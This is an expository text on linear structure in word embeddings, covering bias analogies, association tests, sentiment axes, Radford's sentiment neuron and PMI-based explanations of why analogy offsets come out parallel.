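The gender axis became widely known through analogies, above all the one in the title of the 2016 paper, *man* : *computer programmer* :: *woman* : *homemaker*. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, repeated the best-known examples with the Google News vectors. They used 3CosAdd with and without the usual rule that bars the input words:

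| Question | Input words barred | Input words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* : *doctor* :: *she* : ? | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *man* : *computer programmer* :: *woman* : ? | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

*Doctor* is arguably the only unbiased answer to the first two questions, but the standard method can't return a word from the question, and any other answer can look like a stereotype. The method returns *nurse* only when the question uses *he* and *she*, so it doesn't produce the famous analogy *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : *nurse*. The question is also ambiguous, because the relation could be between a doctor and the patients. The ten words nearest to the sum for *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? include several for professions that treat only women, such as *obstetrician*. If we replace *woman* with *dog*, the answer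 is *veterinarian*, even when input words are allowed.

The method that Bolukbasi and colleagues used to generate pairs gives other answers, which depend on the vocabulary size and the distance limit. With their vocabulary of the 50,000 most frequent words and their limit of 1, *man* : *doctor* :: *woman* : ? gives *midwife*. With the same vocabulary, a limit of 0.8 gives *doctors*, 0.9 gives *nurse* and 1.2 gives *woman*. A vocabulary of 100,000 words gives *gynecologist* at all four limits. The smaller vocabulary excludes *gynecologist* because it is the 51,839th most frequent entry.

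Selective reporting added to the problem. Nissim and colleagues examined three versions of a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias by Manzini and colleagues, whose title gives the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". In the first version, Manzini and colleagues had accidentally reversed their questions, so their result was actually "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They had still found examples that seemed to support their hypothesis by looking through the highest-ranked answers. They corrected the mistake in the second version, but three of its six examples used a word from further down the top ten. When Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the third version, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average.

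Getting *doctor* when the input words are allowed doesn't show that the vectors are free of bias, however. The query amounts to adding the offset from *man* to *woman* to the vector for *doctor*, and an unrestricted search usually returns the word that the offset is added to. The 2016 paper gives a more informative comparison. For *he* : *doctor* :: *she* : ?, the original vectors gave *nurse* and the hard-debiased vectors gave *physician*, with *doctor* excluded both times. That exclusion explains why neither answer was *doctor*, but the change from *nurse* to *physician* must come from the gender components that debiasing altered. The example therefore does reflect an association in the vectors, but the answer alone doesn't show how strong it is.

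Nissim and colleagues object to using analogies to detect human biases in embeddings, and point instead to methods that compare whole sets of words. They don't dispute that embeddings contain these biases.

### Association tests

The best known of these is the Word Embedding Association Test. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, adapted it from the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people sort words into categories. The embedding version replaces reaction times with cosines. It requires two sets of target words, such as female names (*Amy*, *Lisa*) and male names (*John*, *Paul*), and two sets of attribute words, such as family words (*home*, *wedding*) and career words (*salary*, *office*). For each name w, one computes

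s(w) = average cosine of w with the family words − average cosine of w with the career words

The test result is the average s for female names minus the average s for male names, divided by the standard deviation of s over all the names. A value near zero means that neither group is closer to family than the other. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, one reshuffles the names between the two groups many times and counts how often the new difference is at least as large as the original one.

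Caliskan and colleagues used word vectors trained on web text to reproduce a range of biases already known from the psychological test. Female names were more associated with family, and male names with careers. Separate tests replaced names with gendered words such as *girl* and *brother*, and found that the female words were more associated with the arts, and the male words with mathematics and science. Their word-vector test doesn't search for a nearest word, so it has no input words to exclude. Researchers can still influence the result by choosing the word lists, but Caliskan and colleagues took their categories from existing psychological experiments, which left them less room to pick striking examples.

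Although the test involves no analogies, it does involve directions. With vectors of length 1, s(w) is the dot product of w with a fixed vector, the average of the family words minus the average of the career words. The difference between the two groups of names is therefore a dot product of two offsets:

(average female name − average male name) · (average family word − average career word)

A positive result means a direction from male to female words partly aligns with one from career to family words. This is evidence about differences between groups of words, and it doesn't require any two word-pair offsets to be parallel.

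Gonen and Goldberg repeated these three tests on the hard-debiased vectors, using names in all of them. All three associations remained statistically significant, though the association between gender and arts or science was barely so (p = 0.047). None of the three was significant after Ravfogel and colleagues' 35 rounds of removal. That doesn't rule out weaker associations, because each group in the family and career test contains only eight names.

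Later researchers applied the same test to many languages. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language* used vectors from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and from web text in 75 languages, with translated word lists. The stereotypes were stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries.

### Comparison with employment data

If positions on a gender axis reflect society, they should agree with data from outside the embedding. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) compared them with American census data in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They computed one average vector for words for women and another for words for men, then measured how much closer each occupation's vector was to one average than to the other. This is nearly the same as projecting the occupation's vector onto the offset between the averages, and with squared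 distances it would be an exact linear readout.

In the Google News vectors, this measure accounted for 46% of the variation between occupations in the log proportion of women in 2015. Occupations with about equal numbers of men and women had almost no bias on average. Vectors trained on Wikipedia and on web pages also showed the relationship.

The embedding agreed even better with stereotypes. Among occupations that crowd workers had rated for stereotypical gender, the ratings explained 66% of the variation in the embedding measure, while the proportion of women explained 41%. When Garg and colleagues used both to predict the embedding measure, only the ratings were a significant predictor. This makes sense because the vectors are learned from text, so they depend on what people write about an occupation and only indirectly on who does it.

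They then used separate embeddings for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on historical American texts. In every decade, occupations with more women were closer to words for women. A given score also corresponded to roughly the same share of women across the decades. For example, a score of −0.05, slightly towards men, corresponded to a workforce about 12% female.

The average occupation was closer to words for men throughout, but it moved steadily towards the middle between the 1950s and the 1990s, as women's share of these occupations rose. This trend is fairly weak evidence on its own, because any two quantities that change steadily over a few decades will correlate, regardless of cause. The comparisons between occupations within each decade are stronger evidence, because dozens of words have to fall in roughly the right order along the axis.

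## Is sentiment an axis or a single neuron?

A gender axis is fairly easy to build because English has many pairs of common words, such as *he* and *she*, that differ in little besides gender. Fewer pairs differ mainly in sentiment, which is how favourable or unfavourable a word is. *Good* and *bad* are one such pair, but *delicious* describes food and *cruel* describes people, so the offset from *cruel* to *delicious* contains much besides sentiment.

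The words around a word also reveal less about its sentiment than one might expect. People write about good films and bad films, and about good weather and bad weather. A program that learns from neighbouring words therefore tends to put *good* close to *bad*. Suppose *good* is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5) and *bad* is (0.8, −0.2, 0.5). Their cosine is 0.91, although they are opposites. Now compare two other invented words with *good* alone and with the offset *good* minus *bad*, which is (0, 0.4, 0):

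| Word | Vector | Cosine with good | Dot product with good − bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| awful | (0.9, −0.3, 0.6) | 0.89 | −0.12 |
| sunset | (0.1, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.67 | 0.12 |

*Awful* is closer to *good* than *sunset* is, because *awful* and *good* are both words for judging things. Subtracting *bad* from *good* cancels what the two opposites share and leaves their difference in sentiment. Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016) point out in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation* that negative words tend to occur in negative contexts, so some difference should remain in real vectors too.

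### Choosing the ends of the axis

The simplest sentiment axis uses the average of several positive words and the average of several negative ones. An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*, subtract the second average from the first and score each word by its cosine with the result:

score(w) = cos(w, average positive word − average negative word)

They tried this on the Google News vectors with ten positive words, such as *lovely* and *excellent*, and ten negative ones, such as *horrible* and *poor*. A random positive word from a standard sentiment dictionary scored higher than a random negative one 92.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

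An and colleagues tested how much the choice of words matters by making 100 axes, each from one of the ten positive words and one of the ten negative words. *Good* and *bad* reached 92.4%, as much as all twenty words together. *Happy* and *evil* reached only 67.2%, perhaps because one describes a feeling and the other a moral quality. The average over the 100 pairs was 78.2%. Adding the ten nearest neighbours of each word raised the average to 80.6% and the worst result to just over 71%. Many different pairs therefore give an axis that works on other words, but few come close to the best one.

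An and colleagues also built 732 axes from pairs of opposites such as *clean* and *dirty*. The average absolute cosine between two axes was 0.062, barely more than random directions would give. Each pair of opposites therefore has its own direction, and there is no sign of a shared direction for oppositeness. This fits the very low pairing consistency of lexicographic relations in BATS.

### Learning the axis from labels

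Rothe and colleagues learned the direction from words that people had already labelled as positive or negative. Their method, Densifier, rotates the whole space so that the first number of each vector holds the word's sentiment. A rotation keeps all distances and cosines the same, so it adds no information. The first number after the rotation equals the dot product of the original vector with some fixed vector q of length 1, which means that learning the rotation amounts to choosing q. Training looks for the q that maximises

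α × Σ |q · (v − w)| over pairs with opposite labels − (1 − α) × Σ |q · (v − w)| over pairs with the same label

This pushes positive and negative words apart along q and pulls words with the same label together. The parameter α sets the weight of each objective.

Rothe and colleagues trained on 7,633 English words, then compared the sentiment scores of 952 other words with their labels and found a rank correlation of 0.62. Correlations for Czech, German, Spanish and French word vectors were between 0.54 and 0.65. The same method found a direction for concreteness, with a correlation of 0.62, but did much worse for word frequency (0.36 in English). They think this is because a rare word can occur in the same contexts as a common one.

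The method gave good results with only about 300 labelled words. In a SemEval task on Twitter words, it reached a correlation of 0.627 with 77 labelled words, compared with 0.626 for the winner of the original competition.

Rothe and colleagues also tested whether sentiment needs more than one dimension by keeping between one and several hundred numbers per word and measuring how well a weighted sum of them predicted sentiment. One number did as well as many with their own method, but with principal component analysis, predictions got worse once they kept fewer than about 100 components. They concluded that a single dimension is enough to make a sentiment dictionary.

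The comparison shows that the directions in which word vectors vary most are not the ones that best reveal sentiment. But it can't establish that sentiment occupies only one direction, because a weighted sum of ten numbers, or a hundred, is itself a dot product with one direction in the original space. Every version of the test therefore used a single direction, and the versions differed only in how good that direction could be. Other sentiment information could remain after removing q, much as gender information remained after removing the gender axis. Rothe and colleagues expected that telling fear, sadness and anger apart might take more dimensions.

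### Using neighbours instead of a line

A word's sentiment can also be estimated without any axis. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, connected each word to its nearest neighbours and started random walks from ten positive and ten negative seed words. If walks from the positive words reach a word with probability P⁺ and walks from the negative words reach it with probability P⁻, its score is

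P⁺ / (P⁺ + P⁻)

Using both sets of seeds compensates for the closeness of *good* and *bad*. Walks from positive words may often arrive at *bad*, but walks from negative words should arrive there more often.

Hamilton and colleagues compared their method, SentProp, with Densifier on four sets of vectors. These are the percentages of cases in which a positive word ranked above a negative one:

| Training text | Approximate words | SentProp | Densifier |
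|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 100 billion | 90.6 | 93.3 |
| Twitter | 1 billion | 86.0 | 90.1 |
| Financial documents | 20 million | 91.6 | 80.2 |
| American English, 2000s | 20 million | 83.8 | 77.4 |

The single direction did better with vectors from large collections of text, and the neighbour method did better with vectors from small ones. This may be because a clear sentiment axis needs a lot of text to form, while neighbouring words can share a sentiment without one. But the collections also differ in subject and style, so size may not be the only reason.

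An and colleagues later reported that SemAxis beat both methods on the Google News and Twitter vectors. On Google News, they measured 92.2% for SemAxis and 91.0% for Densifier, but Hamilton's group had measured 93.3% for Densifier. SemAxis's 1.2-point lead is therefore smaller than the 2.3-point difference between the two Densifier measurements.

Hamilton and colleagues used SentProp mainly to study how the sentiment of words varies between groups and periods. They applied it to 250 Reddit communities and found, for example, that *soft* is much less favourable in a sports community than in one about toy animals. In texts covering 150 years, more than 5% of the English words that carry sentiment switched from positive to negative or the reverse, including *terrific*, which used to be strongly negative. A sentiment axis is therefore specific to the texts it was built from, and one built from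 modern news could misjudge words in a Victorian novel.

### Scales for size, danger and cost

Opposites also provide scales for properties other than sentiment. In *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features from word embeddings*, Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022) tested axes for 17 features, including size, danger, intelligence and wealth, on nine categories of words, such as animals, professions, cities and first names. Most categories had 50 members. Many combinations of feature and category make no sense, such as size for sports, so they tested only 52.

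For each combination, 25 people rated every item on the relevant scale, for instance how large each animal is. To build the size axis, Grand and colleagues averaged the nine offsets from *small*, *little* and *tiny* to *large*, *big* and *huge*, which gives the same kind of axis as SemAxis. They then projected the animals' GloVe vectors onto this axis and compared the positions with the average ratings.

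The median correlation over the 52 tests was 0.47, and 25 tests were above 0.5. The highest was 0.94, for the gender of first names. The lowest were −0.15, for the cost of cities, and −0.12, for whether a profession works indoors or outdoors. In the median test, the axis put 65% of pairs of items in the same order as people did, compared with 50% expected by chance. Disagreement among the raters can't explain much of the shortfall, because when they were split into two groups, the groups' average ratings had a median correlation of 0.94.

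A few extreme items, such as whales and mice, could have produced the correlations on their own. To check this, Grand and colleagues removed the ten most extremely rated items from each of the 32 tests with statistically significant results. The median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, so the axes also put some of the less extreme items in order.

The size axis comes from six adjectives. Grand and colleagues tested it on nouns without fitting it to any ratings, so its success is good evidence for a linear readout. When they projected the nouns onto the words for only one end of the scale, the median correlation was 0.06, so both ends were necessary. We would expect this if opposites have a lot in common, as *good* and *bad* do in the invented example, but the result doesn't measure their closeness directly.

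The nine offsets behind each axis are only roughly parallel. *Semantic projection* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that each offset had an average cosine of 0.533 with the mean of the other eight, compared with 0.095 with the mean for a different feature. Some of this agreement is automatic because the offsets share words. For example, *large* minus *small* and *large* minus *tiny* both contain *large*. If all six words had vectors of the same length and were equally similar, there would be no size direction, but the cosine would still be 0.43. The success on nouns is therefore better evidence for a size direction than the alignment of the offsets.

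### One unit in a network that reads reviews

A static vector for *good* is the same in "good" and "not good", so a model has to combine words to represent the sentiment of a passage. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) found that a network had learned to do this without sentiment labels.

Radford and colleagues trained their network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It read each review one byte at a time, which is one character in ordinary English text, and predicted the next byte. The network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each step, gates multiply each number by a value between 0 and 1 to set how much of it to keep, and the network adds new information. They used a variant called a multiplicative LSTM, in which each incoming byte has more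 influence on how the memory changes. It had one layer of 4,096 units, so its memory held 4,096 numbers. One pass through the reviews took about a month on four graphics processors.

They then froze the network and ran it on labelled texts. They took its memory after the last byte of each text, squeezed each number into the range from −1 to 1, and trained a logistic regression on the results to predict the labels. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which contains sentences from film reviews, this linear readout correctly classified 91.8% of sentences as positive or negative. The previous record was 90.2%, from a combination of 30 models. Training the readout on a few hundred labelled sentences was enough to beat every earlier result.

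The researchers found the single unit because they trained the readout with an L1 penalty. This penalty adds a constant times the sum of the absolute weights to the error that training minimises, which tends to set the weights of unhelpful units to exactly zero. OpenAI's *unsupervised sentiment neuron*, a post about the research, reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units. When the researchers looked at those units, they found one that closely followed sentiment.

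On IMDB film reviews, this unit's values after the last byte formed two separate peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on the unit classified 92.30% of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for the readout from all 4,096 units and 94.09% for the best method at the time. Radford and colleagues also tracked the unit through individual reviews, where its value rose and fell as the text shifted between praise and complaint. They describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment.

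A single unit is a direction along one coordinate axis, so the cut-off is a linear readout with a weight of 1 on that unit and 0 on the others. A direction with a weight of 0.1 on each of 100 units would be equally linear, but nobody would find it by looking at units one at a time.

An L1 penalty favours the single unit over the spread-out direction. Both weight vectors have length 1, but the absolute weights sum to 1 for the single unit and 10 for the spread-out direction. This makes the penalty a good way to find a useful unit if there is one, but it also means that the other units may carry information about sentiment even if the classifier ignores them.

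### Setting the unit by hand

The network can also write reviews by sampling a byte from its predictions, reading that byte and predicting the next. Radford and colleagues fixed the sentiment unit at +1 or −1 at every byte. If the unit's value would have been 0.4, setting it to +1 is the same as adding 0.6 along its direction, so this is a form of steering in which the amount added depends on the current value.

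With the unit at +1, the network generated "Best hammock ever!" and other enthusiastic reviews. With the unit at −1, the samples included "A waste of time and money" and complaints about poor fit and broken goods. Some negative samples also contained praise, including one that began "Great little item" before complaining that it was hard to attach to a crib. Radford and colleagues suggest the praise may come from the training data, which contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

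Changing the sentiment unit's value changed what the network wrote. This goes beyond the evidence from analogies and gender axes, which mostly concerns what someone can compute from a table of vectors. The unit's value also varies with the sentiment of real reviews, unlike the fourth number in the earlier example, which was always zero. The same direction can therefore be used to read sentiment and to control the output.

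The evidence for control is less precise than the evidence for the readout. Radford and colleagues printed a small set of random samples and didn't measure how often the generated reviews had the intended sentiment. They also didn't report the effect of fixing other units. The praise in the negative samples could mean that other units carried sentiment too.

### Why sentiment might settle in one unit

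Radford and colleagues call it an open question why the network represented sentiment in this way, but they offer two suggestions. The first is that sentiment helps predict the text. "I would not" is more likely to follow several sentences of complaint than several sentences of praise, so a network that tracks the tone can better predict many of the characters that follow.

The other suggestion is that the LSTM's gates favor storing sentiment in one unit, because they act on each unit separately. If one unit holds sentiment, the network can preserve it for hundreds of characters by keeping that unit's gate near 1 while clearing other units at the end of each word. If sentiment were spread over 100 units that also held spelling or grammar, clearing that information would erase part of the sentiment too. Word2vec has no gates, and rotating both of its sets of vectors together leaves its predictions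 unchanged, so its training objective doesn't favor aligning sentiment with one coordinate.

This explanation is plausible, but Radford and colleagues didn't test it by, for example, training a network without such gates on the same reviews. Even with the gates, a network won't necessarily represent every concept with a single unit.

### Weaker results outside product reviews

The representation worked best on short reviews of products and films. On two other standard datasets of such reviews, its accuracy was 91.4% and 86.9%, above the previous records of 86.3% and 83.1%. It fell short of the record at telling subjective sentences from objective ones (94.6% against 95.5%) and at judging the polarity of opinions in a more general collection (88.5% against 93.3%).

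Results on 598,000 Yelp reviews showed another limit. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, then rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousand-fold. With all the data, it reached 95.22%, slightly below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that used counts of word sequences. Radford and colleagues point out that Yelp reviews discuss location and atmosphere, which product reviews rarely mention. They also think that a model working byte by byte concentrates on the last few sentences of a long text.

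The model's weakest result was on a test of how closely two sentences are related in meaning. Its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, while a model trained on books reached 0.86. The test uses descriptions of pictures and videos, such as "A sea turtle is hunting for fish", which are very unlike product reviews. Sentiment was especially useful for predicting the reviews the model was trained on, so we can't assume that other concepts also had their own units.

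### Sentiment in the other 4,095 units

A classifier using all the units was only 0.58 percentage points more accurate on IMDB than one using the sentiment unit alone. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all of the network's information about sentiment. That doesn't follow, because the other units might contain much of the same information. Testing this requires removing the sentiment unit and measuring how accurate a classifier is with the rest.

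Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, did this with the published network. They trained classifiers on all the units, on all except the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. The table gives the percentages correct on the Stanford sentences, two other collections of short reviews, and the full-length IMDB reviews:

| Units used | Stanford | Film reviews | Customer reviews | IMDB |
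|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Removing the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. Donnelly and Roegiest note that accuracy rose on the Stanford sentences, but the increase was about two sentences in a test set of fewer than 2,000, so it could easily be chance. The remaining units together did better than the sentiment unit alone on all four datasets. The single unit came closest to the full set of units on IMDB, the dataset Radford and colleagues had used for their comparison.

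Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit on the Stanford sentences. This confirms that information about sentiment is widespread, but the test is uneven because it compares 100 units with one. If each of 100 units differs between positive and negative texts by only 0.3 of its standard deviation, and their random variations are independent, the average of the 100 units differs by 0.3 × √100 = 3 of its own standard deviations. The average can then separate the texts well even though each unit alone does so poorly. More surprisingly, when they tested the units one by one, a few others came close to the sentiment unit.

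At each step, every unit's output feeds into the update of all the others, so a strong sentiment signal in one unit is likely to be partly duplicated elsewhere. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit only from the classifier's input, after the network had read the text with the unit in place. We therefore don't know whether the other units would still carry as much sentiment if the unit were missing while the network read. Removing it during reading would better test whether the network depends on it.

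The chip maker Nvidia, and later Donnelly and Roegiest, trained their own versions of the model, and each found one unit with a much larger weight than the rest. In both cases, the unit had the opposite sign from the original, with high values for negative text. The sign doesn't matter, because the network would work the same way if the unit's values and the weights that use them all changed sign.

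Donnelly and Roegiest also examined what the memory represents at the end of a text. They added "Wonderful" to every test sentence and used the classifier with all the units. Accuracy on the Stanford sentences fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, about what one would get by calling every sentence positive. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. One extra word hardly affected the much longer IMDB reviews, but ten reduced accuracy to between 50% and 53%. When they averaged the memory over the whole text instead of taking its final value, accuracy on the Stanford sentences without extra words was lower, at 88.03%, but adding the words did not reduce it.

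These tests used all the units, so they don't isolate the sentiment unit's behaviour, but they fit the description of it as an estimate of local sentiment. A person who reads a long complaint followed by "Wonderful" would probably take the last word as sarcasm, whereas the final memory mostly reflects the word itself.

A network trained directly on sentiment labels can use many units to represent sentiment. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) examines a network with 256 filters, which are units that respond to short patterns of words. It measures whether each filter pushed the prediction towards positive or negative on about 4,000 Stanford examples. Almost every filter consistently pushed in only one direction, with many positive filters and many negative ones. This is less surprising than the sentiment unit, since this network was trained only to predict sentiment.

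Later researchers have mostly looked for groups of units. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traces the idea of "emotion neurons" to Radford and colleagues, but uses the term for a set of neurons that respond selectively to particular emotions. It cites a 2025 study that found such sets in the Llama language models. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) found that separate neurons in GPT-2 small, a transformer, respond to different kinds of negative phrasing and contribute to one shared sentiment direction.

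## Why would word counts produce parallel offsets?

Word2vec learns only from which words occur near each other. If *queen* minus *king* points roughly the same way as *woman* minus *man*, the cause must lie in those co-occurrences or in the way training compresses them. Most explanations start from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance. For a word w and a neighbouring word c,

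PMI(w, c) = log( P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c)) ) = log( P(c | w) / P(c) )

where P(c | w) is the probability that a word near w is c. PMI is positive if c is more common near w than elsewhere, and negative if it is rarer.

### What word2vec's dot products estimate

In *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014), Levy and Goldberg proved that skip-gram with noise words aims for dot products equal to PMI minus a constant. The training task shows why. Suppose the program draws k noise words for every true neighbour. It then sees w with c as a true pair in proportion to P(w, c), and as a false pair in proportion to k P(w) P(c). The best estimate of the probability that the pair is true is therefore

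P(w, c) / ( P(w, c) + k P(w) P(c) )

The program's own estimate is 1 / (1 + e^(−c · w)). The two are equal when

c · w = PMI(w, c) − log k

For example, if k = 5 and two words occur together 20 times as often as they would by chance, the right probability is 20 / (20 + 5) = 0.8. This requires a dot product of log 20 − log 5 = 1.39.

Now imagine a table with a row for every word, a column for every neighbour and the value PMI − log k in each cell. Training looks for word vectors and neighbour vectors whose dot products reproduce this table, which mathematicians call factorising a matrix. (Word2vec's usual settings also skip some very frequent words and adjust how often it draws each noise word, so the real target differs slightly.)

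### Equal ratios give equal offsets

If the dot products match the table exactly, subtracting the formula for *man* from the formula for *woman* cancels both P(c) and log k:

c · (woman − man) = log( P(c | woman) / P(c | man) )

So the offset records how much more likely each neighbouring word is to appear near *woman* than near *man*. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) describes several explanations of analogies that build on these probability ratios, beginning with the 2014 paper in which Pennington, Socher and Manning introduced GloVe. Later researchers also assumed that, for every neighbour, the ratio for *king* and *queen* is about the same as the ratio for *man* and *woman*.

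Here are some invented numbers, showing how often three words occur among 100,000 neighbours of each word:

| Neighbour | man | woman | Ratio | king | queen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| she | 100 | 800 | 8 | 50 | 400 | 8 |
| he | 800 | 200 | 1/4 | 1,200 | 300 | 1/4 |
| throne | 1 | 1 | 1 | 200 | 200 | 1 |

*She* is eight times likelier near *woman* than near *man*, and eight times likelier near *queen* than near *king*. With logarithms to base 2, both offsets have dot products of 3 with *she*, −2 with *he* and 0 with *throne*. If the ratios match for every neighbour in the vocabulary, then

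c · ( (queen − king) − (woman − man) ) = 0 for every c

The difference between the offsets is then at right angles to every neighbour vector. If the neighbour vectors span the space, only the zero vector is at right angles to all of them, so the offsets are equal.

The argument doesn't require *king* to be close to *queen*. In this example, *throne* is two hundred times more likely to appear near *king* and *queen* than near *man* and *woman*, and this doesn't affect the result. The argument therefore explains parallel offsets, but only indirectly explains high scores on analogy tests, which depend heavily on closeness.

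This explanation also suggests why inflections have the most regular offsets. Levy and Goldberg observe that a few common words distinguish the forms of a verb. For example, *will* comes before *walk* but not *walking*, while forms of *be* come before *walking* but not *walk*. The same words distinguish *read* from *reading*, so the ratios should be similar for many verbs. But the neighbouring words that distinguish *Paris* from *France* include the names of Parisian streets and French regions, which don't help distinguish *Tokyo* from *Japan*.

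### Neighbours that only queen has

*Queen* also refers to a size of bed and to a rock band whose singer was Freddie Mercury. We can add two rows to the invented table:

| Neighbour | man | woman | Ratio | king | queen | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bed | 10 | 10 | 1 | 20 | 80 | 4 |
| Mercury | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 32 | 32 |

If each word's vector is the list of its PMI values for the five neighbours, *woman* minus *man* is (3, −2, 0, 0, 0) and *queen* minus *king* is (3, −2, 0, 2, 5). The cosine between these offsets is 0.56, and it would be 0.87 if *Mercury* were dropped from the neighbours.

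*Mercury* distorts the result most, even though it is rare, because PMI depends on ratios. Levy and Goldberg found the same emphasis on rare words in real PMI vectors. The neighbours that contributed most to the similarity between *woman* and *queen* were names such as *Adeliza*, a medieval queen. *She* and *her* came to the top only when they sorted the shared neighbours by frequency.

Equal ratios guarantee equal offsets, but real ratios are never all equal, and the derivation doesn't show how much they can differ before the offsets stop being roughly parallel. It also assumes vectors long enough to reproduce the whole PMI table, and vectors of a few hundred numbers are too short for that.

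### Analogies from the counts themselves

If the regularity comes from co-occurrence statistics, one should be able to find it without training an embedding. Levy and Goldberg tested this by using PMI values directly as word vectors, with negative values set to zero. They counted neighbours separately for each of the two positions before and after a word. With 189,533 words in the vocabulary, each vector had about 760,000 entries, though half of the words had no more than 415 entries above zero. They compared these vectors with word2vec vectors of 600 numbers, trained on the same Wikipedia text. These are the percentages correct:

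| Test | Method | PMI vectors | word2vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 grammar questions | 3CosAdd | 29.0 | 54.0 |
| 8,000 grammar questions | 3CosMul | 56.8 | 59.1 |
| Google test set | 3CosAdd | 45.1 | 62.7 |
| Google test set | 3CosMul | 68.2 | 66.7 |
| Google test set | PairDirection | 0.8 | 14.5 |
| SemEval ranking | PairDirection | 45.2 | 44.8 |

With 3CosMul, which multiplies similarities instead of adding them, PMI and word2vec vectors did about equally well overall. PMI vectors were better at capitals, and word2vec was better at past tenses and at male and female counterparts. Levy and Goldberg concluded that word2vec preserves patterns already in the counts and doesn't discover new ones.

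This explains why very different embedding methods, some of them highly nonlinear, produce similar linear structure, which *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations* (2015) calls a mystery. The methods all learn from the same regularities in text.

The PairDirection scores are the best evidence about direction. Count vectors and word2vec vectors scored about equally on SemEval, but word2vec did much better on the Google questions. One possible reason is that a count vector with 760,000 entries retains every peculiarity of a word, such as *queen* occurring near *Mercury*, while a word2vec vector has only 600 numbers and can't retain them all. Compression may therefore make shared directions easier to find, even if it doesn't create them.

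### A random walk through a space of meanings

Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, tried to explain why short vectors would be enough. They assumed that every word has a position in a hidden space of meanings, and that a text is produced as a point moves slowly through this space, with words near the point more likely to appear. Nearby words therefore tend to occur together. If the words are also spread evenly in all directions, the dot product of two word vectors approximates their PMI. Under these conditions, the compression reduces the effect of unequal ratios and the analogies hold.

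The weak point is the assumption that words spread out evenly, which Fournier and Dunbar (2021) call a very strong precondition in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*. Korchinski and colleagues have a way to check it. If no direction were special, a short list of equally important directions would account for the PMI table. In real text, a few directions matter far more, and the most important ones correspond to recognisable differences in meaning. Korchinski and colleagues also think it unlikely that contrasts such as male and female would appear in the vectors but be unrelated to the geometry of the true space of meanings.

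*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) gives another account, which links PMI to the lengths of word vectors. The account requires the four words of an analogy to lie in one plane. Fournier and Dunbar doubt that real words meet this condition, because the offsets between those words are far from parallel. The account also assumes part of what it is meant to explain, since the corners of any exact parallelogram lie in one plane.

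### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales tried to avoid such geometric assumptions in *Analogies Explained* (2019). They relied instead on paraphrases, which they defined as groups of words that occur in the same surroundings. For example, *king* might paraphrase *man* and *royal* together. They argue that *man* : *woman* :: *king* : *queen* holds if {*woman*, *king*} paraphrases {*man*, *queen*}, meaning that the words around *woman* and *king* when they occur together have the same distribution as the words around *man* and *queen* when they occur together.

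To see how this leads to a parallelogram, suppose that *woman* and *king* occur independently of each other, both in text generally and near any given word c. Then

log( P(c | woman, king) / P(c) ) = PMI(woman, c) + PMI(king, c)

The same formula applies to *man* and *queen*. If the two pairs are paraphrases, the left-hand sides are equal, and so

PMI(woman, c) + PMI(king, c) = PMI(man, c) + PMI(queen, c)

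Moving *man* to the other side gives the analogy sum, king − man + woman = queen, in PMI values. Allen and Hospedales also include error terms. One measures how far the pairs are from being paraphrases, and others measure how far the words in each pair are from being independent. If word2vec vectors are roughly a linear compression of the PMI table, the equation also applies to them.

Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. The linear step was fairly accurate. For the 10,000 most frequent words, the vectors predicted from PMI had an average correlation of 0.64 with the word2vec vectors, and for *king* the correlation was 0.83.

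The paraphrases did much worse. Only 16% of the pairs needed for the BATS analogies, such as *king* with *woman*, occurred together within the five-word window. For the other 84%, the error terms aren't defined. Yet word2vec vectors trained on the same text with the same window got normal scores on BATS.

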